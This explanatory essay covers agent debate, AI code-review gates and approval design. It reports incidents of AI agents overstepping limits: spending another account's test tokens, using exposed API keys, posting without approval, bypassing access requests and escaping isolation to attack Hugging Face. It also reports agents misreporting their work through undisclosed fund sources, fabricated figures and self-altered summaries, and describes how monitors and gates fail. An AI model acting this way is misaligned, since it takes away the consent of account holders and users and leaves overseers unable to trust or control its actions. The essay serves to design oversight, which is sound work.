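If only one of the three agents starts with the right answer, the vote is already wrong, so conformity doesn't change the result. But it does remove the disagreement that might have led someone to run a test or ask a person. Once all three agents answer 48, the final answers no longer show that one of them had been right.

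*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with two controls. Groups of ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice and voted. The questions included a science set that also covered logic, econometrics and accounting. In the debates, each agent saw short explanations from the other nine. In one control, the agents revised alone, and in the other they read explanations of unrelated problems.

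| Questions | Model | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Science | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Science | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

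Revising alone did better than debate in every row and used less than half as many tokens. In the most striking result, Ministral's agents abandoned right answers in mathematics 70% of the time. But the researchers limited each mathematics answer to 350 tokens, and Ministral's agents averaged about 338 in the final round of debate, so many answers were probably cut off. On the science questions, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, the same model abandoned right answers only 14.8% of the time.

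The smaller differences are also less certain than they look. Bertalanič and Fortuna used 1,017 mathematics problems for Qwen but only 100 questions for every other row, with three runs of each. For Llama on mathematics, 20 results were right only when the agents revised alone, and 15 were right only when they debated. Those counts give a p-value of about 0.5, but the paper reports 0.155. The experiment is good evidence that debate didn't help these small models, but weaker evidence that it usually harms them.

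There is some direct evidence that correct minority answers disappear during debate. After the last round on the mathematics problems, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the correct answer 70.3% of the time when they revised alone, but 64.5% of the time when they debated. For Llama, the figures were 54.7% and 48.7%. The gaps on the science questions are harder to interpret because those questions had four options, so ten agents guessing at random would include the correct one about 94% of the time.

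Conformity can correct errors as well as cause them. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports both effects for Qwen3-8B in ordinary debate across four benchmarks. Agents in a correct minority switched to the wrong majority's answer 23% to 51% of the time, while agents in a wrong minority switched to the correct majority's answer 65% to 79% of the time. Debate therefore tends to strengthen the majority answer, which a vote would have chosen anyway.

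In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), debate was never significantly better than a comparable vote when one agent had been misinformed, and it was worse on a set of ethics questions. The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers more often, which gave it more chances to win them over, though it wasn't especially persuasive when it disagreed. When most agents were misinformed, debate could do better than voting, because a vote would have followed the misinformed majority.

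Larger models may be less likely to give in to peers who are wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) put models in groups with seven peers. When no peer supported the right answer, models with at most 4 billion parameters gave in 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for models with at least 27 billion. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect the opposite, because a 32-billion-parameter model matched the most common peer answer 95.4% of the time in a preliminary test. But that measure also counts cases where the model adopted a right answer, so it doesn't show that the larger model was more easily misled. Still, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

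### From choosing an answer to guarding a gate

Most of these experiments test whether a judge can pick the best answer, while a gate has to decide whether any answer is good enough. Suppose two agents each propose a fix for 100 bugs. For 40 of the bugs, one of the two fixes works, and for the other 60, neither does. A judge that picks the working fix 76% of the time, the rate at which Khan's model judges picked the right answer, merges about 30 working fixes. If it has to pick a fix for every bug, it also merges about 70 broken ones.

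The agents could instead debate whether to merge or reject one change. The base rate of correct proposals then matters again. If only a tenth of the proposals were correct, a judge that gave the right verdict 88% of the time, like Khan's human judges, would still merge more wrong changes than correct ones.

Elasky and colleagues' results apply best here because their judge marked a single solution as correct or incorrect. The results support adding a critic that is better than the judge at finding errors, as long as the judge checks the critic's claims. They also suggest caution about letting the proposer argue for its solution without a critic, because on the puzzles the proposer's explanations helped the judge recognize correct solutions but also made it accept more wrong ones.

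A team could go further and assign an opponent to attack every proposal. This might help because Elasky's critics erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions, and an agent that has to object can't simply approve. But its objections would be less informative. Suppose an ordinary critic objects to 70% of wrong changes and 10% of correct ones. An objection from it then multiplies the odds that a change is wrong by 7. An objection from an opponent that always objects doesn't change those odds by itself, so the judge has to work out whether each objection is sound. A judge that is easily persuaded would reject more correct work.

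An opponent assigned to attack a change may argue less well when it believes the change is correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect in its title, and the effect would help a judge dismiss bad objections. Elasky and colleagues did not test an assigned opponent, so it is unclear whether one works better than a critic that is free to agree. It seems safest to let an assigned opponent block a change only when it has evidence, such as a failing test.

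Neither kind of critic helps with an error that both debaters share. Suppose both agents in the prime-counting game believe that 91 is prime, although it is 7 times 13. They give the same count and never argue about that part of the range, so the judge never tests 91. The rules reward an opponent for exposing a mistake, but the opponent has to notice the mistake first. Since models often make correlated errors, two copies of one model are a poor choice of debaters. The judge also needs some evidence that doesn't come from either debater.

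Convergent debate is riskier at a gate that requires every reviewer to agree. Suppose each of three reviewers accepts 90% of correct changes and 30% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. All three accept 72.9% of correct changes and 2.7% of wrong ones, so a unanimous approval multiplies the odds that a change is correct by 27. If they instead confer and the minority always gives way, the group unanimously accepts anything that at least two reviewers would have accepted separately, which is 97.2% of correct changes and 21.6% of wrong ones. A unanimous approval then multiplies the odds by only 4.5.

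Real reviewers neither make fully independent errors nor always conform, but experiments show that debate makes their errors less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents improved only slightly on their initial vote. It consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer, and it made them more likely to be right or wrong together. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that a panel of critics is often several copies of one model, so the critics can share errors even when the proposer is a different model.

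Discussion can still improve the work, as it did when Yang and colleagues compared peer discussion with a separate reviewer. A team can keep that benefit by letting agents discuss a draft and then giving the finished version to reviewers who took no part in the discussion. If there are several reviewers, the system should record each verdict before any reviewer sees another's. If the verdicts differ, the system can run a test or refer the work to a person.

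## When does an agent authorize its own work?

Even careful, independent reviewers offer no protection if work can take effect without their approval. The proposer effectively authorizes its own work when it skips the review, or when the surrounding software carries out an action that a reviewer rejected.

Silent self-authorization means that an agent treats its own judgement as the required permission and tells nobody. Either no review happens, the system doesn't enforce the verdict, or the proposer's own view of what is acceptable overrides the review. Sometimes the agent doesn't decide to authorize itself, but the software treats a missing verdict as consent, so the work still goes ahead on the proposer's judgement alone. A reviewer's honest mistake is different, because the reviewer does examine the work and the system follows its verdict, even though that verdict is wrong.

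Suppose that a share *s* of wrong work takes effect without a binding review, and that the reviewer passes a share *a* of the rest. The share of wrong work that takes effect is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*.

If *s* is 10%, then 37% of wrong work takes effect with the example reviewer, whose false-accept rate is 30%. Lowering that rate to 3% still lets 12.7% take effect, including the 10% that never went through a binding review. A team that already has a good reviewer may therefore gain more by closing the ways around review than by improving the reviewer.

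### An agent that decides it needs no permission

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a coding task during training. It had to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and publish smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on a test network called Sepolia. Publishing there requires a fee in test tokens, which have no value outside testing. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), which relays OpenAI's incident report, the model could choose how to complete the task. But OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it found.

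The model first tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then looked for accounts whose keys were already public, checked 362 addresses, and found one with enough tokens. Its reasoning log shows that it considered whether using the funds was ethical. In the passage quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, it concluded "Fine" after deciding that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the tokens "valueless".

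The model spent the tokens and published the contracts. Its final report said the task was complete but did not mention that it had used another account's funds. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI found the case 91 days later, on 25 September, while reviewing the activity of older models.

Only the account holder could give permission to spend from that account, even if the model was right that spending the tokens would do little harm. OpenAI's report also separates harm from permission, warning that a model may substitute its own estimate of the harm for the account holder's consent. An agent that reasons this way is limited only by that estimate, which could be badly wrong when real money is involved.

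It is less clear that the model meant to conceal what it had done. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says the agent hid the act, but OpenAI is quoted as saying only that it "did not disclose" the source of the funds. The reasoning quoted in the press explains why the model thought the spending was acceptable and includes no plan to deceive anyone. But an innocent omission is as much of a problem for a reviewer as a deliberate one.

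If a reviewer had received only the final report, its approval would have given the team no evidence about whether the model had permission. An honest report could have read exactly the same if OpenAI had supplied a funded wallet, with the contracts published and the prototype updated, so the reviewer would have been equally likely to approve in either case. A stronger reviewer or a larger panel would have the same problem if it read only that report.

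A reviewer that also knew the task's terms might ask who had paid the fee, but it would need the transaction record to find out, and by then the model would already have spent the tokens. A gate has to come before the transaction to prevent the spending.

OpenAI has disclosed similar behaviour in other tasks. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September 2026, includes six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which a user asked for earnings figures. The model searched for exposed API keys, which are credentials for online services, and used them without authorization. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested. In another, a user wanted a source for an answer about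 lake sizes, so the model uploaded, without telling the user, a file that it could cite.

OpenAI cautions that these individual instances don't indicate how often its models misbehave, but the instances do suggest that the wallet case was not a one-off. In both instances, a reviewer reading only the final answer would have seen a plausible source and had no reason to ask how the model got it.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions has a better chance of catching a problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its developer documentation, describes one that can stop a conversation when it identifies a possible problem. But the monitor works asynchronously, so an agent may finish an action before the monitor flags it. OpenAI also warns that the monitor can miss problems, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

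### A rule that exists only in the prompt

A developer can add a review step by writing "ask before you post" in the agent's prompt. This makes unapproved posts less likely, but if the agent holds the credential for posting, it can still post without asking.

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows what can happen when an agent skips approval. According to Futurism, which relayed reports by The Information and The Verge, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data that they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

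Futurism's account does not make clear whether the agent had been told to ask before posting. If there was an approval step, it did not stop the agent from posting. A credential that only allowed the agent to save drafts would have stopped it from posting on its own, although the engineer might still have approved the wrong answer.

Meta replied that no user data was mishandled, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee who acted on the answer knew it came from a bot and should have checked it. This is partly fair, since a person made the harmful change. But the incident also shows why a team should count an agent's message as an action. The agent caused the exposure without needing access to the data, because a person with more access followed its advice. A gate that covered only technical changes would have let the message through.

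A stop instruction can fail in the same way. Futurism also reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw control of her computer, and that it nearly deleted her whole inbox while she was telling it to stop.

An agent may also bypass a review to be helpful. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Without being told to, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly.

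Current models seem to be much better at respecting an explicit refusal. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on 100 customer-service tasks each in a simulated shop. Each model ran every task once with an approval and once with a rejection, and no outside control blocked rejected actions. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, though with only 100 rejections per model, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. They also carried out no rejected actions in 72 further runs with added pressure, such as an urgent shipping deadline.

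These results are consistent with the wallet case. In the shop, the model had been given a clear "no", whereas OpenAI's research model had no explicit decision about that account and made its own. A prompt may therefore work fairly well for passing on a decision someone has already made, but less well for making sure the agent asks for a decision.

### A failed review that counts as approval

Some systems accept the work when a reviewer fails to return a readable verdict. Tanveer's pilot compared three reviewers on mathematics problems. One was recorded as accepting 72 of 100 answers, but 16 of those 72 (22%) were counted as acceptances only because the verdict was unreadable.

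In an experiment, this default mainly makes the reviewer look more lenient than it is, but at a gate, those 16 answers would take effect because the proposer submitted them.

The table shows how a 16% failure rate would affect the example reviewer, which passes 90% of correct changes and 30% of wrong ones. It assumes that 50 of 100 changes are correct and that reviews of correct and wrong changes fail equally often.

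| Failed reviews | Correct changes merged | Wrong changes merged | Share of merged changes that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 16%, counted as acceptances | 46 | 21 | 69% |
| 16%, counted as rejections | 38 | 13 | 75% |

Blocking a change when the reviewer fails to return a verdict keeps the merged changes as reliable as they would be if the reviewer never failed, but it holds back 7 more correct changes. Rerunning each failed review would recover most of them. If the failures were independent, about 2.6% of changes would still lack a verdict after the second attempt.

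However, reviewers may well fail more often on bad changes, because a long or confusing change is more likely to make a reviewer run out of room and is probably also more likely to be wrong. Accepting by default would then do more damage than the table shows, because it would let through the changes that most needed review. It would also reward a proposer for work that is hard to review, even if the proposer made it so by accident.

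If the software stores a review that ended without a verdict as "approved", nobody who reads the log later can tell it from a real approval. A third status, "no verdict", would make these cases easy to count.

### A rejection that nothing enforces

A system can also record a reviewer's rejection and carry on anyway. Deng and colleagues looked for this in public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting automated steps. For example, a language model might draft a reply to a customer, and a person might click Approve or Reject. The next step should send the reply only if the person approved it.

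Their audit started from 5,606 public workflows. Of these, 267 had a built-in wait step, and 221 of those also had AI-related steps. On 15 October 2026, the researchers chose 100 workflows with approval paths that looked possible to interpret. They ran the steps after each approval twice with the same content, once with Approve and once with Reject. They intercepted calls to outside services to see which messages the workflow would have sent or changes it would have made.

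| Stage of the audit | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Selected | 100 |
| Both runs reached the end | 67 |
| Approve led to the protected action | 65 |
| The two runs could be fairly compared | 59 |
| Reject stopped the action | 55 |
| Reject did not stop the action | 4 |

Three of the four failing workflows never checked which button the person had clicked. One sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production, and the third published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path but then set the item's status to "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

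All four workflows contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only for that step would have passed them. The researchers found the faults only when they clicked Reject and looked at what happened next.

The rate of four out of 59 (6.8%) is not an estimate of how common the fault is in companies, because the researchers picked workflows that suited the test and the audit doesn't show how many of them anyone uses for real work. The reviewer was a person in each case, but an AI reviewer's rejection could be lost in the same way, because the faults came after the verdict.

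Refusals can also arrive too late to have any effect. In another test, Deng and colleagues used simulated banking tools with Agno, a framework for building agents. A user approved one transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. In all four runs with each model, the software carried out the first transfer before it processed the new message. The conversation recorded the withdrawal, but the pending approval stayed valid. These were constructed cases, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

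### Can agents give each other permission?

Agents that work together sometimes develop rules that resemble a gate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organization METR, describes an extreme case from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

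The agents adopted conventions such as HOLD, VETO, "owner" and STOP, which helped them manage shared infrastructure and avoid disrupting each other's work. The conventions sometimes failed, and the agents came into conflict.

No agent in the group had permission to attack Hugging Face, so none could give that permission to another, however many of them agreed. Similarly, two employees who lack the authority to sign a contract don't gain that authority by agreeing to sign it. Someone who saw only an exchange in which one agent proposed a step and another vetoed it might still mistake it for a working review.

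The vetoes also served the agents' shared project, and Hugging Face had no say in them. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the message board quickly joined in.

A reviewing agent's veto has authority only if someone responsible for the system has given the agent that power and the software enforces its verdicts. Otherwise, the other agents can ignore the veto.

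### Keeping permission out of the proposer's reach

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect against a misbehaving agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, even if an attacker controls the agent, and the approval must cover exactly the action that takes place.

Separate credentials meet the first condition. In Vuppala's proposed design for access requests, the assistant can file a request and check the result, but a different service holds the credential that changes permissions. If the assistant tries to make the change itself, the application blocks it, whatever the assistant's reason. After a person approves the request, the service reads the details from the stored request and ignores anything the assistant says about them. As with a coding agent that can't merge its own changes, this works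 only if the proposer can't obtain the other credential.

A team has to limit which outside systems an agent can reach as well as which credentials it receives. Withholding credentials would not have been enough in the wallet case, because OpenAI hadn't issued the keys the model used. The account's keys were public, and the model had internet access. The Block reports that OpenAI has since added safeguards against live internet access in similar cases.

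Tying an approval to one exact action meets the second condition. European payment rules already require this for many purchases: the code that a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee shown. For an agent, the system can store a precise description of the proposed action, show it to the reviewer, and later carry out only the stored version. The approval should also expire and work only once.

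Many systems don't yet ensure that the action an agent takes is the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and could test this in eight. In four of those, the action could still change after it was approved.

The reviewer also needs a description that the proposer didn't write. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 current language models to approve or refuse actions, some of them harmful. The models caught 30% of the harmful actions when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when they read one that trusted software had generated from the action itself. In one example, the agent sent a report to the user's boss as requested but secretly copied in another address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the trusted one, which listed both recipients.

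The false-accept rate fell from 70% when the reviewer read the agent's account to 2% when it read the trusted description. An approval based on the agent's account could multiply the odds that an action was harmless by at most 1.4. With the trusted description, the factor was about 42, even though the models also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled harmful ones. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test material, so the true refusal rate may be lower. The study used only language models and simulated human approvers, so nobody has tested whether people improve as much. But changing what the reviewer reads had a far larger effect here than changing or adding a reviewer did in most experiments.

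Even a well-designed approval step covers only the actions that someone has decided need approval. People can also tire of reviewing requests. In the simulations, an agent that sent a flood of requests got a harmful action past a simulated human approver 45% to 60% of the time. Limiting the number of requests would help, as would treating repeated requests after a refusal as a reason to suspend the agent.

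The fail-safe rule that treats a missing verdict as a rejection should also cover an unreadable verdict, an expired approval, and an approval for a different version of the work. This rule causes less disruption if retrying is safe. In Vuppala's design, resubmitting an identical request after a timeout returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The system must also notify someone when work is waiting. Deng and colleagues found that CrewAI, another agent framework, failed to complete 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, even though it had stored the approvals. Teams that lose this much approved work are likely to try to bypass the gate.

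Logs let a team discover an unauthorized action after it happens, but only if the proposer can't write or edit them. ITPro reports that OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model had altered the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. A reviewer that relied on those summaries would have been trusting the proposer's version of events. The system that receives each action should keep its own record of who acted, which credential they used and which approval covered the action.

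Somebody also has to check that record. OpenAI had a log of its model's reasoning in the wallet case, but nobody noticed the spending for three months. A program could compare actions with approvals every day and report any action whose exact version a separate account hadn't approved beforehand. It would miss actions in systems the team doesn't record, such as a stranger's wallet, so it also needs the log of the agent's network traffic.

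Before relying on a gate, a team can test it with one harmless action. The team should approve the action once, reject it once, make the reviewer fail once, and have the proposer try to act without asking. After each run, the team should check the system the action targets, because the approval screen may show a rejection that didn't stop the action. The approved run matters as much as the others. When Deng and colleagues tested a program that never acted, it prevented all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones.

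## How have reviewing agents performed in companies?

Companies turned to reviewing agents because coding agents were producing changes faster than people could read them. Published figures now cover hundreds of thousands of these reviews, but they are little help in judging how well the agents work as gates. Companies report how many comments their agents make and how often developers act on those comments, but rarely how many bugs the agents miss. Most of the figures also come from companies that built the reviewers themselves.

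### More changes than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that provided its records but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (changes that developers submit for review) per engineer within a year. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

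The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues estimated that it had raised output by a factor of about 1.5, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

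The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

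For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the study. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 per 100 original pull requests to about 99. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, so the reviewing agent was effectively the gate for those changes.

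The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are mildly encouraging about code quality, but they don't show that the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. The human reviewers may not have been catching many bugs, or the AI-written changes may have been safer ones. Someone also has to notice a bug before undoing the change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for a long time. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects and incidents and that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

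Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use.

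### Why Cloudflare abandoned the single prompt

The most detailed company account is Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, first tried several existing AI review tools, but found them too inflexible for a company of its size. It then gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The model produced many vague suggestions and reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and it advised engineers to add error handling to functions that already had it.

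A broad request tends to produce noise because most code is sound. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 pieces of code, of which 10 contain a bug. If it flags 7 of the 10 bugs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound code, it makes about 57 comments, and only about one in eight is right. Asking it to look for more kinds of problems gives it more chances to flag sound code wrongly. If the prompt includes only the changed lines, the reviewer also can't see the surrounding code that could show that a suspected bug is harmless.

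Cloudflare replaced a single prompt with up to seven specialist agents. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, software releases, compliance with the company's engineering rules, and the upkeep of the instruction files that coding agents read. Each agent has lists of what to report and what to ignore. The security agent, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare says telling the model what not to report was the most valuable part of the prompts.

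A coordinator, running on a more capable model, then reads all the findings. It merges duplicates, drops findings it judges speculative or false, and checks the source code when it is unsure. It follows fixed rules to reach its verdict.

| What remains after filtering | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no risk to live systems | Approve with comments |
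| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Any critical problem, or a risk to live systems | Block the merge |

Each specialist checks for different problems, so seven of them don't provide seven independent checks for the same bug. If the security agent misses a security flaw, there may be no other agent looking for it. The coordinator removes false alarms, but it can also discard correct findings, which could lead to false acceptances. Cloudflare acknowledges that the rules favour approval.

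The number of agents depends on the size of the change. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, but any change to a file that looks related to security gets the full set. The smaller review makes sense for a typo fix, but a short change can still do a lot of damage.

Cloudflare has dealt with some of the failures that can turn a missing verdict into an approval. If a model reaches its length limit partway through an answer, the system detects this and tries again. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one from the same family. This switch lets reviews continue during an outage, but it may change the gate's error rates without anyone deciding to.

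### What Cloudflare's numbers show

Cloudflare's results are all self-reported. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, its review system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. It reviewed the average merge request 2.7 times because engineers kept submitting revisions. Half of the reviews finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds, whereas engineers had often waited hours for a first human review.

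The average review cost $1.19, which comes to about $3.25 per merge request and $156,000 for the month. Cloudflare counts one of the models as free, though, because it runs on the company's own platform. These costs are a weak argument against having an agent review every change.

The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, or 1.2 per review. Cloudflare breaks down 145,207 of them by specialist agent, and 7,425 of those (5%) were critical. It says the security agent had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own table the code-quality agent's share is 8.6%. Cloudflare doesn't say how many of the reported problems were real. Repeat reviews must also list unfixed problems again, so the total may count some problems more than once.

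Cloudflare's engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment. They did this 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests, and Cloudflare calls this the number it is proudest of. But the rate is a poor guide to false rejections because it includes merge requests that the reviewer approved, which engineers have little reason to override. The share of blocked merge requests that engineers overrode would be more useful, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many the system blocked. If it blocked 3,000, for example, and every override lifted a block, engineers overrode nearly 10% of the blocks.

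Engineers may have used some of the 288 overrides to skip the review rather than to disagree with it. They can use the command to ship an urgent fix, and the system checks for the command before a review begins.

Engineers can also dispute a finding by replying to it. If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the problem as resolved. If they write "I disagree", the coordinator reads the explanation and either accepts it or argues back. Cloudflare doesn't mention an exception for critical findings or say how often developers reply this way. The reviewer's power to block is therefore weaker than the rules suggest, because the author of a change may be able to settle an objection by dismissing it. This may be reasonable when the author is an experienced engineer, but it would be a serious weakness if the author were another agent.

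Cloudflare says the system can't replace human review with today's models. The agents often don't know why engineers designed a system a certain way. They can notice that a change alters the interface between two programs, but can't confirm that every program using the interface has been updated. They also struggle with bugs that appear only when events happen in a particular order. In all these cases, the evidence lies outside the code under review, so adding another specialist that reads the same code would probably not help much.

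### How OpenAI trades missed bugs against false alarms

OpenAI faced the same problem with noise but trained a model specifically for code review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately accepted more missed bugs to get fewer false alarms. They reasoned that developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or often wrong, and it then catches no bugs at all.

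They express the value of a comment as

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the extra harm from a false alarm. A comment is therefore worth making when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the reviewer should report it when it is at least 21% sure. If the bug would take a 40-hour week to fix, the threshold falls to 0.6%. A comment that would save only 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

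Under the formula, a reviewer should therefore usually stay quiet about style but flag possible disasters even when it is less confident. The formula also assumes that each comment can be judged separately, but a long run of false alarms may make developers ignore the next correct comment, which is a reason to count lost trust as part of *F*.

A reviewer tuned this way may not be a good gate. If it doesn't report a possible bug because it estimates the probability at only 15%, a developer who reads the change may still find the bug. But if the absence of a comment counts as approval, the bug gets merged. OpenAI uses different settings for the checks it runs while training its coding models, because there it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate more false alarms.

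Trębacz and colleagues also found that a reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs. Most earlier attempts had shown the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code, as Cloudflare's first prompt did. Human evaluators judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, which is better evidence than a count of comments, though OpenAI ran the evaluation itself. This is one of the few results from industry that support giving a reviewer more evidence to reduce both missed problems and false alarms.

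### Reviewing code from the same model

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its code reviewer are the same model given different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests may differ.

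They got a less reassuring result when they tested the new reviewer, with different amounts of computing, on problems that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster with less computing. We would expect this if the proposer and reviewer shared some blind spots, although the problems in Codex's code may have been harder to find.

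The test probably overstates the reviewer's performance. The test set includes only bugs that an earlier model had reported, so it leaves out any that OpenAI's reviewing models consistently miss. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the set contains only known problems. The remaining 64% of Codex's pull requests received no comment, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those had bugs.

OpenAI says that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, but gives no figures. It also reports that more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive, but that figure excludes people who didn't react. OpenAI's warning about over-reliance seems well founded. Trębacz and colleagues fear that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a growing number of changes had no human review, which shows how a team could gradually start doing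 this.

### Accepted and ignored comments

Within OpenAI, code authors respond to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments by changing the code. The share of comments that identified real bugs could be higher or lower. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because changing the code is quicker than arguing. OpenAI notes that authors often make these changes with help from Codex, and a compliant coding agent may change code that was already correct. Authors may also ignore a real bug because they are in a hurry or plan to fix it later.

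Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, 40 about real bugs and 60 about matters of taste. If authors act on 35 of the bug comments and 18 of the taste comments, 53% of the comments lead to a change. A reviewer that made 100 comments about real bugs would also score 53% if authors ignored 47 of them. The score doesn't count bugs that the reviewer never mentioned.

An independent study, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), found that developers were less receptive to CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewing agent. It examined 31,073 comments that had received developer feedback, from 10,191 pull requests in 239 GitHub repositories. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the other 7.3%. Many of the rejected comments were false alarms. Others repeated something already known, went beyond the purpose of the change, or conflicted with what the developer intended.

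This doesn't show that CodeRabbit is worse than OpenAI's reviewer. The study covers only comments that received feedback, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree. OpenAI's engineers may also be more patient with their own company's product. The rejection rate isn't a false-alarm rate, because developers can reject a correct comment for being redundant.

CodeRabbit commented more on whether code worked than on how easy it would be to maintain, but the comments about whether it worked were more likely to be invalid. Reviewers usually block a change because they think the code doesn't work, so a team that let such a reviewer block changes might stop a lot of sound work.

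*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 7,416 comments by reviewing agents on 4,532 pull requests that were also written by agents. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve, and the comments on them were, on average, less relevant or clear. This fits Cloudflare's decision to keep comments few, although difficult changes may both attract more comments and take longer.

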